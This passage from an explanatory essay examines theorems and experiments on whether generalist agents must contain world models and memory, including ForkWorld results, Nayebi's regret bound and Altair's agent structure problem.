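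If the Q-learner keeps the answers for every goal it has learned, it will eventually meet the theorem's conditions, and an observer will be able to recover p. If it overwrites them, it never meets the conditions, because it is good only at its latest goal. It gets the missing information from the environment each time, much as Brooks's robots looked again instead of consulting a map.

Richens and Everitt distinguish applying what an agent already knows from retraining in the new environment, and they deliberately study only agents that can't retrain. An agent that relearns each task can do without a broad model, but only where mistakes do little harm and each task lasts long enough to make learning it worthwhile.

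Richens and colleagues suggest that if an animal had to solve simple navigation tasks at the first attempt, perhaps because failure meant death, it would need a world model. That model could then support other abilities, such as imagination and reasoning about intent, so explaining them wouldn't require special social or environmental pressures. But natural selection can produce a good inherited response after many animals have died of bad ones, so a population can learn by trial and error even when its members can't. Danger therefore favours a model only if the dangers are too varied for inherited responses to cover.

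### Agents that must work out where they are

Both theorems assume that the agent receives the relevant information about its task. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* studies agents that aren't told which environment they are in. As the last section explained, if two environments require different actions in a state that such an agent has to pass through, it needs to reach that state with different memories in each environment.

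The agent's choice depends only on its goal and its memory. If its memory had the same probability distribution in both environments, its actions would too, and it would often choose wrongly in at least one of them.

The paper turns this into a bound. If the agent chooses a good action at least 95% of the time in each environment, the two distributions of its memory must differ by at least 0.9 in total variation, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never overlap. If the two environments were equally likely, someone who saw only the agent's memory at that point could identify the environment at least 95% of the time.

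To meet this requirement for a single goal, an agent needs only two Q-tables and one bit of memory to select between them.

The experiments use ForkWorld, a small grid where a corridor leads to a fork with an upper and a lower arm. The "up" and "down" actions work normally in one version and are swapped in the other. The agent is told which arm it has to reach the end of, but not which version it is in. Agents without memory succeeded 19% of the time, less than the 50% expected from picking an arm at random, because they often failed to commit to an arm at the fork. Agents with memory succeeded between 75% and 88% of the time.

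The researchers then tried to predict the version from each agent's internal activity at the fork. Their predictions were no better than chance when the agent first arrived. After the agent had entered an arm and come back, the predictions were right at least 97% of the time for agents with memory and 50% of the time for agents without it.

On the first arrival, the corridor has given the agent no clue about the version, so its memory must have the same distribution in both. By the theorem, no agent can then be close enough to optimal in both versions. The agents with memory did well only because a wrong first step in ForkWorld adds just two moves. If the wrong arm were a trap, memory would not help on the first visit, and no agent could average more than 50% over the two versions.

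The paper's other result, on decoding local transition probabilities, requires the much stronger assumption that the memory is enough to predict the values of one-step test goals. If the goal is to be in B at the next step, the value of x in A is p, so the assumption is nearly the same as the conclusion. The paper doesn't derive this assumption from the agent's success. In ForkWorld, a decoder using one recurrent agent's memory predicted the next state at the fork with an error of 17%, compared with 46% for always guessing the most common outcome. For the agent without memory, the decoder did no better than that guess.

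Nayebi derives requirements on an agent's memory from its success. Suppose two histories end with the same observation, but some event has a probability of at least 75% after one and at most 25% after the other. An agent whose memory is the same in both cases must bet the same way, so its regret averages at least one third. If the agent also chooses well between events and lotteries, an observer can recover the probabilities of those events after each history.

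### What it takes to contain a model

So far, "model" has meant a recoverable model. Richens and colleagues consider recoverability enough to say that an agent contains a model. Since the policy determines the kernel, they call learning the policy "informationally equivalent" to learning a world model.

One objection is that the world model comes mainly from the extraction procedure, not the agent, because someone has to devise the goals, know the binomial distribution and ask the agent thousands of questions. The agent contains a model in the sense that a telephone directory contains the owner of every number, although a reader who has only the number may have to search the whole book.

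Richens and colleagues can reply that their procedure is the same for every agent and every environment, and that its only input is the policy. If it returns 0.7 for one table and 0.2 for another, the difference must come from the tables. The difference is unlikely to be luck, since only one of the 2,048 ways to fill the 11 rows about B keeps the failure rate within 0.1. Researchers who train a probe on a particular agent can't make this reply as easily because, as Richens and colleagues note, the model may then be in the agent, the probe or the two together.

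This reply shows that the agent contains the information, but not that the agent can use it. The directory example illustrated this gap, which also concerns people who work on the *agent structure problem*. Altair (2024), in *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem*, traces the problem to a 2022 post by John Wentworth and asks when agent-like behaviour implies agent-like structure. That structure consists of a world model that starts out uninformed and updates on observations, a planning module that uses the model to predict the results of possible actions, and a representation of what the agent values. A giant lookup table could behave just like such an agent, but in Altair's view it has no agent structure.

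Altair proposes to run every possible policy in a wide class of environments, keep the ones that perform well and discard those with very long programs, which is meant to remove the tables. Altair hopes that the remaining policies must have more agent structure as the runs get longer and the required performance gets higher. This isn't yet a precise conjecture, because "structure" still needs a definition. Altair would find a disproof as exciting as a proof.

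The environments also have to vary in the right way. An agent that keeps to the left wall will find the exit of any maze without loops, so its success across many such mazes provides no evidence of a world model.

A structural definition may also be too strict. A program could repeatedly guess at a world that fits its evidence, adjust its plan slightly to suit that world and then discard the guess. It would never store a model of what it believes overall, and an inspector might find no separate planning module. Yet its final plan could depend on the evidence in the same way as an ordinary planner's.

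We could instead edit the agent's predictions and observe its behaviour to see whether it uses them. Richens and colleagues warn that this can be circular. If we require an agent to respond consistently to such edits, we require it to adapt to interventions, and by the 2024 theorem an agent that does so already has a causal model. The warning applies if we assume that the agent will respond consistently, but less so if the experiment allows the agent to fail.

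A lookup table would fail this test. A planner that stores p as 0.7 can give the same answers as the table to all the ten-try goals. If we change the planner's stored probabilities for x in A to 0.2 for B and 0.8 for C, its answers change for five values of k in the goals about B and for five in the goals about C. But editing one row of the table changes the answer to only one goal.

We could also give both agents a kind of goal for which the table has no row, such as reaching C from A within three steps. The planner can calculate that the best chance of success is 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.3, or 0.51, and turn down a lottery with a 50% chance. The agents would also differ if p fell to 0.2 and both watched a hundred tries of x in A. A planner that updates its estimate of p would revise all its answers at once, while the table would need a separate correction for each goal.

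The appropriate meaning of "contains a model" therefore depends on the question. Recoverability is enough for someone who wants to extract a model from a capable agent, or to know whether such an agent could exist in an environment too complex to learn. Someone who wants to predict how the agent will handle an unfamiliar kind of goal needs to know whether it uses a model. The experiment by Richens and colleagues can't help with that, because they built their agents to plan. The edits to the Sokoban network did test whether it used a model, but that network had only one kind of task. A more informative test would be to edit an agent that had learned to achieve a wide range of goals without anyone building a model into it.
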